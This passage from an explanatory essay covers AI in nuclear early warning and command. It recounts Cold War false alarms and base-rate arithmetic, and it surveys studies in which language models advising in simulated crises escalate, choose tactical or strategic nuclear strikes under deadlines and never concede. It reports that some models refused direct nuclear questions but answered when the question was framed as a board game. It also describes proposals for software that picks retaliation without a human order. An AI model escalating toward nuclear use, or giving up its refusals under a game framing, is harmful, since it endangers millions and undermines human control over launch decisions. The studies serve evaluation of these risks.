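If radar confirms an attack 15 minutes before impact and NORAD takes eight minutes to assess it, as it did during a false alarm in 1979, seven minutes remain to brief the president, make a decision and transmit the order. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, similarly estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A missile launched from a nearby submarine could land before NORAD finished its assessment.

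These deadlines are partly a matter of policy. Hays describes three choices: to launch on warning, wait for the first explosion, or absorb the whole attack and then respond. A president who waits risks losing land-based missiles and command centres, but missile submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate. The United States deliberately doesn't reveal which it would choose.

### No recorded attack to learn from

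No country has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack, so a classifier built to recognise one has no real examples to learn from. The correct label has been "no attack" every day since the United States switched on its first missile-warning radar in 1960. A program that always gave that answer would have had a perfect record, but it would be useless because it could never detect an attack.

Test launches, one substitute for examples of real attacks, produce real heat and radar tracks, but they usually involve few missiles, flying in expected directions. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, mentions 50 to 60 Soviet test launches, most of which officers quickly dismissed because the missiles were heading somewhere harmless. A program can learn to recognise a launch from such tests, but recognising an attack is harder.

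The difference mattered in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands set off a threat assessment conference. The sensors had correctly detected missiles, but the first calculation of where one of them might land covered an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a daily report published by the National Security Archive. The conference ended five minutes later, after officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

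Engineers can simulate a larger attack, but they have to guess how many missiles to include, where they come from and what the enemy does to the sensors first. A program trained on the simulation would learn those guesses, as with the simulated village described earlier.

Even the rate of false alarms is uncertain, because it depends on what counts as an alarm. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven since 1960, or about one every two and a half years. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences held in 1979 to examine detections of possible threats to North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Both counts may be right, since Brzezinski presumably left out events that officers dismissed quickly. Every alarm on record was false, so a program trained only on recorded alarms would learn to ignore them.

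### The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow fed into the live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls the story of a wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

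According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD was confident there was no attack eight minutes after the data first appeared. Staff contacted the radar sites, which reported no missiles. Officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A classifier trained on simulated attacks might have rated this alarm as more likely to be real than any other, because the data on the screen came from a simulated attack.

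The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may actually be about the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that a military aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, but others have since questioned that date. A night-time call would also fit the June 1980 alarm, which began at about 2:26 a.m.

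That alarm started when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the number soon jumped to 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Twelve minutes later the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 intercontinental missiles that it showed as having already landed, which the officers there had good reason to doubt. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, records that the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time real missiles would have arrived.

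The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent them a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Hart and Goldwater found that officers soon recognised the error because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts received different numbers. Three days later the same fault caused another alarm, despite a software change meant to catch it.

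Much of the evidence against the June alarm was already in the warning system. A simple program with no machine learning could have compared the direct sensor data with NORAD's message and reported the mismatch. Strategic Air Command afterwards told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should make that comparison themselves before alerting the crews.

On 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet warning system falsely reported a small salvo of American missiles. The usual explanation is that its satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, later said that he broke protocol by not passing the alert to Moscow, according to the Arms Control Association. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only a few missiles.

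Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more than five missiles. He based that expectation on his understanding of strategy, not on the satellite data. But a small first strike aimed at command posts was at least conceivable, and an enemy who knew that a program followed Petrov's rule could easily have exploited it by opening an attack with five missiles.

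In January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the coast of Norway, and Russian radar operators thought it might be the start of an American attack. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that President Boris Yeltsin said the launch led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system. Operators then saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance. Someone in the Russian government had the notice, but it apparently never reached the radar crews, whose mistake it would have prevented. The analyst's note about the school at Minab likewise failed to reach the people who needed it.

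### Why a run of good outcomes proves little

None of these alarms led to a launch, and American officials gave much of the credit to people. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the human part of the system had correctly judged the false data in June 1980, and that the country had not come close to nuclear war. Brown told Carter that he had lost some confidence in the computers but trusted the "human safeguards".

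The record is too short to support much confidence. Let q be the chance that people respond to a serious false alarm by launching. If they have handled four such alarms correctly, the earlier equation gives

(1 − q)⁴ = 0.05

and q could still be as high as 53 per cent. Counting all 147 possibly threatening detections from 1979 and early 1980 lowers the limit to about 2 per cent, but officers dismissed most of those before anyone came under pressure. The sample is also biased, because if a false alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to include it in the count.

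The good outcomes in 1979 and 1980 were not only luck, because officers had strong evidence that no attack was coming and they used it. It is less certain how they would have acted on weaker evidence. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officers might have gone much further if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of these alarms, or if relations with Moscow had been tense. He also criticises officials for blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician when the design of the system was at fault.

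People can also fail by ignoring a real attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead them to do this, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of faulty data. The record contains no real attack, so we can't use it to answer that question.

### How likely is an attack, given an alarm?

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on what officers believe before the alarm sounds. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, which would mean one attack in about 2,700 years. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises one false alarm per 1,000 days, close to the rate in Brzezinski's memo. Then

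P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

so an alarm means an attack about 0.1 per cent of the time.

The effect of a second sensor is easier to calculate with odds, the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack. An alarm multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.001, or 990. If a second sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, its alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again, and the probability of an attack rises to about 50 per cent.

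But suppose the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms. Its alarm then multiplies the odds by only 0.99/0.1, or about 10, and the probability of an attack is about 1 per cent. Agreement between the sensors is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears, though the second sensor is still well worth having because it would not go off for nine in ten of the first sensor's false alarms.

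If a crisis raised the chance of an attack that day to one in 1,000, the same calculation would give very different answers.

| Warning | Ordinary day (1 in a million) | Crisis (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, one false alarm in ten repeated | 1% | 91% |

The sensors and their data are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the base rate. There are no past nuclear attacks from which to calculate how often a given kind of crisis leads to one. Officials have to estimate this rate from diplomacy, troop movements and what they know of the other side's leaders, and two well-informed advisers could easily differ by a factor of ten.

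A crisis may also change the error rates. In a scenario Hays describes, Russia disperses its mobile missiles while hackers attack NATO's networks and satellites pick up ambiguous heat. If such activity made false alarms ten times as common, the chance that a single alarm in the crisis column meant an attack would be only about 9 per cent. An officer who relied on the peacetime error rate would put that chance at 50 per cent.

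Sensor errors are correlated when different instruments share equipment, software or assumptions. In 1979 one computer system showed the same false attack at three headquarters, which could look like three separate confirmations. Machine learning could create a less visible link. If one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in its training may affect both readings, even though the instruments detect different things. Showing officers each sensor's data directly, as in June 1980, would preserve some of the sensors' independence.

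Even a 99.9 per cent probability of an attack may not justify a launch. In the threshold formula used earlier for the launcher, B is now the benefit of launching before the missiles land, and C is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If C is 1,000 times B, a president should launch only when the probability of an attack is above about 99.9 per cent. Submarines that would survive the attack raise the threshold further, because they make B smaller by allowing the country to retaliate later.

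### Where experts want AI, and where they don't

Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, wants no AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. So does Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favours wider use of AI in nuclear planning. Several governments have promised something similar. Experts disagree more about using AI in the work that comes before the decision.

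Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who sorted possible uses into eight groups, from research and maintenance to directing nuclear forces. They thought AI might be less risky in research but could create extreme risks in decision support. The summary suggests prioritising tasks such as maintenance and finding software vulnerabilities, and taking care that programs approved for these tasks do not gradually take on more sensitive ones.

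Early warning falls between these extremes. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes three ways in which AI could reduce false alarms:

- It could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The arms company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force in 2024.
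- It could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches.
- It could look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

Searching for faulty sensors seems the most promising use, because equipment breaks often enough to provide real examples and engineers can usually find out afterwards what went wrong. Comparing launches can also draw on data from decades of tests, though it will work less well on a new type of missile. Agahi cautions that a program able to detect a launch may still lack the political and military context to tell whether the launch is a threat.

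A better filter would also make each alarm more convincing. If it made false alarms ten times rarer, a single alarm in the crisis example would mean an attack 91 per cent of the time instead of 50. That would be progress if the new rate were correct. But by the rule of three, engineers would need about 82 years without a false alarm to show that the rate is below one per 10,000 days, and little of that time would fall in a crisis. They could test the filter on old sensor recordings, but not under the conditions of the next confrontation.

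Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warnings clearer sooner, leaving time for longer conferences with more people. One specialist at the Federation's meeting said that delay can itself calm a crisis, since diplomacy through human channels slows everybody down. Both are right if leaders use the time saved to think. But military organisations often use it to act faster, as American commanders did with Maven's target lists. Hays advises against putting speed first. He thinks letting software that nobody can inspect assess threats and drive decisions to launch on warning is among the highest risks.

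Shanahan worries most about AI outside the nuclear system. A language model might summarise intelligence reports for analysts, whose assessment then reaches the president's advisers, who do not know that a model was involved. An error could pass through several such steps and appear to be independent confirmation, much as the fault in 1979 appeared on several screens. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and would help, although analysts may not always know which of their own sources used generative AI.

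It is unclear how much nuclear command systems already use AI. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. Five months later, participants in the Federation's meeting said that AI was already part of some of these systems. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as AI, since warning systems have used automatic signal processing since the 1950s.

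The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if that person relies on assessments written by AI or has no time to question them. It recommends that every nuclear-armed country regularly carry out independent reviews of how its weapons might be used by accident or without authorization, and that these reviews cover AI. Such reviews could find hidden connections between systems, but they could not certify that the whole arrangement is safe because, as Shanahan notes, no simulation captures how it would behave in a real crisis.

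In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) proposes using AI to forecast how an enemy will respond. In his example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. A model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance that China does nothing, and a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam or Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several. Peters writes that it is irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict such reactions better than people can.

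That may be true, but nobody can currently find out whether AI predicts them better, because there have been no such cases against which to check a model's calibration. Even if there had been 30, with three nuclear replies, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate of such replies would run from about 3 to 26 per cent. Human experts' estimates are no better tested. A model might still help planners by suggesting reactions they had not considered, which would not require it to give percentages.

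## Language models as advisers in simulated nuclear crises

The forecaster that Peters proposes would only estimate how an enemy might respond, but an officer could also ask a general-purpose language model what the government should do. Researchers can't test such advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they invent crises and record what the models choose. The results depend heavily on the design of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was tested in three of the experiments, almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in one and almost always did in another.

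### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a copy could send messages and take up to three other actions, with options ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three opening scenarios: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

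All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and they tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. No model de-escalated over the course of a simulation, according to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). But the same model controlled all eight countries in each simulation, so a flaw in that model could affect them all. A government that consulted a model about a human opponent would not face that danger unless the opponent was consulting the same model.

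*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game. Players could choose among 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5's choices did not differ significantly from the experts' on 16 of these actions, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less.

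In this study, all three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI-enabled weapon choose targets. Other researchers therefore oversimplify when they cite the study as evidence that models are more aggressive than experts. More worryingly, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing listed the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

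In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let five models answer in their own words. When the researchers repeated a question, all five models gave answers that differed in substance, not just in wording. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, perhaps because fewer replies were reasonable.

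Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. At 1, the value in this study, the model picks each word with the probability it assigned to it. At 0, it always picks the most likely word, so its answers hardly change. This hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. A model that gave "blockade" a probability of 51 per cent and "air strike" 49 per cent would recommend the blockade every time, and an officer reading the answer wouldn't learn how close the choice had been.

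### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, staged longer games between rival models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal, which declared its own next move, and an actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options: eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure, and ten nuclear steps. Each option had a value that the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000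 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side with the higher move gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game.

| Model | Reached 450 or more (tactical use) | Reached 850 or more (strategic threat) | Reached 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
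| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is based on only 14 appearances, counting a game in which a model played itself as two. Claude's zero is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent. The figures for tactical use may also be too high, because they count every move worth 450 or more. That includes the moves worth 850 and 950, which are threats but rank above actual strikes on military targets.

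GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with deadlines. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit, while the other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight appearances and won six. In one game, whichever of two states held more territory on turn 15 would get all the mineral rights they were competing for. GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn came. It reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", chose a tactical strike and won.

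The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. One said the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and another said "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

The models' forecasts of one another failed in a way that resembles distribution shift. Near the end of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch a conventional offensive, because GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. But GPT-5.2's behaviour changed once time was running out, and it chose nuclear strikes instead.

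Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of a game in which, according to the briefing, whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe move and the software raised it to strategic nuclear war. One was a final warning, valued at 950 on the escalation ladder, and the other was several tactical strikes, valued at 725, which GPT-5.2 described as "strictly limited" to military targets. To imitate technical failures and unauthorised action, the software raised 5 to 15 per cent of nuclear-level choices by one to three steps, and only the side that made the move learned that the increase was an accident.

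GPT-5.2 therefore never chose all-out war. But a leader who followed its advice would depend on fallible people and machines to carry it out. If each nuclear-level move has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, ten such moves have a 65 per cent chance of causing at least one accident.

In roughly 650 choices, no model ever picked a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest move any model made was to return to pre-crisis positions, in 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models able to learn escalation but not surrender, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules offer a simpler explanation. A side that made a concession lost territory unless its rival conceded at least as much. No game could end in a negotiated settlement, and several briefings warned that a side that backed down would lose allies or invite new challenges.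 In October 1962, by contrast, Kennedy and Khrushchev could each give something up, and Kennedy could keep his concession secret.

### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation and the rest concern arms control, another country's weapons programme, or whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and adding sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

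In the escalation questions, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up 8 per cent of ERNIE's answers, the lowest share, and 23 per cent of GLM's, the highest; both models are Chinese. Across all the models, nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it. Restraint in a crisis did not predict cooperation elsewhere, since Claude declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

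All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, with a range from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. This sounds worse than it is. If a model gave its favourite answer with the same probability p every time, all five runs would agree on it with probability p⁵, and

p⁵ = 0.43

gives a p of about 0.84. But at least four runs would then agree on more than 80 per cent of prompts, and the actual figure was 67 per cent. The models must have been close to certain on some prompts and badly divided on others. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

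On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences could reflect prejudice in the training data or real policy. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The researchers read a sample of answers closely, and a quarter of those for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences bias, because that would require a neutral standard.

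Wording that added pressure had less effect. The researchers added one sentence saying that the country's survival was in danger and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not significantly increase it for the other five models. A version that mentioned a tactical strike rather than a strategic one had a significant effect only on DeepSeek.

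The researchers also checked whether the order of the options had produced the results. They shuffled the options for every run, and in the escalation questions the models picked each of the five positions between about 17 and 23 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected if position did not matter. The bias was larger in some arms-control questions, where Llama chose the second of two options 65 per cent of the time, but shuffling keeps this bias from favouring either answer.

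To test whether the fixed options excluded answers the models would otherwise give, the researchers repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. Their alternatives usually combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy with force in reserve. At least one of two reviewers matched 28 of the 40 alternatives to the model's usual answer, and only one alternative had a nuclear element. So the list of options probably didn't cause the models' readiness to threaten, though it did make their answers cruder than a real adviser's would be.

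### Reasoning in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of a question changes a model's advice. The model advises Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a resource and is the only side with nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds follow a script. In the last round, the model chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 launches nuclear weapons, destroys Beta and wins the game with no possible retaliation. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and it doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Nine models played in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each version.

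When Alpha was far ahead and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing, the language made little difference. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was ahead, but five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in either language.

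Another test separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet played the game in which Alpha was ahead, but was also instructed to do all its analysis in one language.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of reasoning clearly mattered more than the language of the prompt, but the result in the first cell is just as important. Claude had launched in 40 per cent of English runs without the added instruction. Telling it to reason in English, which most officers would regard as harmless, raised the rate by 53 percentage points, almost as much as the switch to Japanese lowered it.

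Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with human suffering, and that a model draws on this when it reasons in Japanese. Claude's Japanese answers mentioned moral costs more often. In English, Claude launched in one of the 13 runs where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This doesn't show that moral reasoning caused the restraint, because a model may add moral words to justify a choice it has already made. Claude Sonnet's launches also fell to zero in French when Alpha was ahead, so Japan's history can't be the whole explanation.

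### What a test can show when no answer is correct

GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs in Touchent's game. In Payne's tournament it reached 450 in 64 per cent of its appearances, and in the benchmark it chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers. In Touchent's game the model had to win and faced no penalty for launching, while in the benchmark it only had to choose a course of action. None of these figures can be taken as the rate at which GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

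Testers can still find some faults without knowing the right answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next, on identical facts, one answer is worse than the other unless the two options are about equally good. An officer could also exploit the inconsistency by asking repeatedly and showing the president only the answer the officer prefers. If a model recommends a nuclear option in one run out of five on average, an officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that advice at least once.

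Reporting the results of many runs would prevent this, but the figures could be misread. If a model recommends a blockade in 60 of 100 runs, that describes how the model's answers are distributed, not the chance that a blockade is the best choice.

A simulated crisis differs from a real one because nobody dies in it, and a model that recognises a game may play to win. The difference is enormous for people but smaller for a language model, which would also receive only a description in a real crisis. That description would probably contain pages of conflicting reports and no scoring rule, so the games with the most explicit rewards are the weakest guide to how a model would act. Some researchers use simulations for another purpose. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses them to study theories of international relations and does not mainly aim to show that models behave like human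 leaders or states.

People also escalate in war games, so a model's rate of nuclear use means little without a human rate from the same game. The tournament, the benchmark and the Japanese experiment have no human rate. Rivera and colleagues cite older research in which heavily computerised war games led to nuclear use more often, but those programs were not language models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models made similar choices to people in the first round but diverged later. They mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and showed little of the adversarial reasoning found in the nuclear tournament. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that language models are more warlike than people.

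The models in these studies are also older than today's, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. Newer models may give better advice, but progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee it. In the Taiwan game, the newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, and two years after Shrivastava and colleagues reported inconsistent answers, the benchmark showed the same problem in a new set of models. A government considering a new model should assume it has the same weakness until repeated runs show otherwise.

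A larger gap in the evidence is that the tournament and the benchmark recorded only what models chose, and did not test whether an officer prone to automation bias would have followed them. A recommendation affects the outcome only by influencing the person who reads it.

### Would training for restraint help?

Developers could train models to be more cautious. Payne suspects that training on people's ratings already explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, although he can't prove it from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the training made GPT-5.2 slower to escalate but did not stop it from escalating under pressure. More training might help, but engineers would have to test it with many deadlines, languages, countries and instructions, and the next crisis could bring a kind of pressure they hadn't tested. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused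 to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike but answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game.

Training could make the advice more consistent. A model that rejected every nuclear option would be consistent across all five runs. But someone has to decide how restrained the model should be. In the threshold formula used for the launcher and for early warning, this means setting the harm of a wrong decision relative to the benefit of a right one before anyone knows what the crisis is about. Goldfarb and Lindsay's account would require officials to state in advance which action should follow from which finding, and few could do that for a nuclear crisis.

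The results by country show why developers would find it hard to choose between training a model to give every government the same advice and training it to follow each government's policy. Uniform advice would contradict the declared policy of some governments. A model that followed each government's policy would recommend nuclear threats more readily when advising Pakistan than when advising India, and its developers would have helped make those threats more routine.

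Restraint also carries a risk if an opponent can count on it. In the games without deadlines, rival models came to predict that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and they escalated against it. The scoring exaggerated the damage because it rewarded any move that was more forceful, but a real enemy who knew how a government's adviser usually answered could exploit its restraint in the same way.

A staff could avoid part of the problem by asking the model to list objections to a plan instead of recommending one. The model's training would still affect which objections it listed, but officers could judge each one on its merits, and differences between runs would be useful because they would give officers more objections to consider.

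In the clearest cases, it may be right to decide in advance what a model should advise. Hardly anyone would want a model to recommend destroying a country that can't retaliate and has already lost, as GPT-5.2 did in nearly every run of that game, so a rule against such advice would have few drawbacks. A rule on threats, which made up most of the nuclear answers in the benchmark, would be harder to set because nuclear-armed governments disagree about when a threat is justified.

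## Who may order a launch: automatic retaliation and promises of human control

A government can ignore a language model that recommends a nuclear strike, because the model can't launch anything itself. Some strategists have considered letting software retaliate without an order. They argue that after a surprise attack a country's leaders may be dead or unwilling to give the order.

### The case for retaliation that nobody can stop

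Nuclear deterrence depends on convincing an enemy that an attack would bring retaliation. Suppose an enemy expects to gain G from a surprise attack, expects to lose L if the victim retaliates, and puts the chance of retaliation at r. The threat deters the attack when

r > G / L

A surprise attack might kill the leaders or cut their communications, which lowers r. The possibility that a surviving leader will hesitate also lowers it, since retaliating after the missiles have landed would kill millions more people without bringing anyone back. If the enemy sees a 50 per cent chance that an order could get through and a 50 per cent chance that the leader would give it, r is only 25 per cent. A machine that always retaliated would bring r close to 100 per cent. An enemy who believed in the machine would not attack, so the machine would never have to fire. On this argument, a leader's freedom to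 reconsider is a weakness, because the enemy can count on the leader not to retaliate.

The same formula suggests that automation often adds little. If the enemy expects to lose 100 times what it could gain, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it, and 25 per cent is far more than needed. Automation matters mainly to a country with few weapons and vulnerable leaders, whose enemy might hope to escape retaliation altogether. A country with missile submarines at sea needs it much less. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast discussion, argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

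### Perimeter and the officer in the bunker

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system monitored sensors for radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure. If these indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated this as a sign that the leaders were dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

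Other descriptions emphasize the automation more. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites a book by the journalist David Hoffman, which says the system became "ultrafast and automated" after Soviet leaders gave the order. The paper dates the system to the late 1980s and says the leaders meant to activate it only if they feared losing control of their forces. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that the system still works and that Russia has improved it. Outsiders cannot easily check this or find out how much freedom the officer would have had to refuse.

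Perimeter reacted to explosions, not to warnings of approaching missiles. None of the Cold War's false alarms would have met its conditions, because no weapon had gone off. Leaders who trusted it also had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, since killing them would not have prevented retaliation.

In terms of deterrence alone, the officer was a flaw in the system because he too might have hesitated, but the Soviet Union kept him anyway. He would have had little information beyond sensor readings and a dead communications line, but he could at least have considered whether an accident had caused both.

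### The proposal for an American counterpart

Lowther, who specializes in deterrence, and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider a system of its own. They feared that new weapons would leave a president too little time to respond. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, and one expert they quote estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, would take about six minutes from launch to impact. Under their plan, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

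They point out that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the software would make its own assessment of the incoming threat.

| System | What sets it off | What happens last |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Nuclear explosions and a lost link to the leaders | An officer decides |
| Lowther and McGiffin's proposal | Software's assessment of an incoming attack | Software picks a response the president approved earlier |

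Whether a system acts before or after impact matters as much as whether an officer takes part in the decision. A system that acts before impact depends on early warning, which produces false alarms. If the system waits for explosions, the decision does not have to be made within six minutes.

Lowther and McGiffin also list three alternatives. The United States could build forces that can survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming. Or it could station fast weapons near its rivals, so that they face the same time pressure and have a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin do not insist on the AI option, and they acknowledge that one of its main weaknesses is that an AI cannot practice nuclear war over and over, as the program AlphaGo Zero did with Go.

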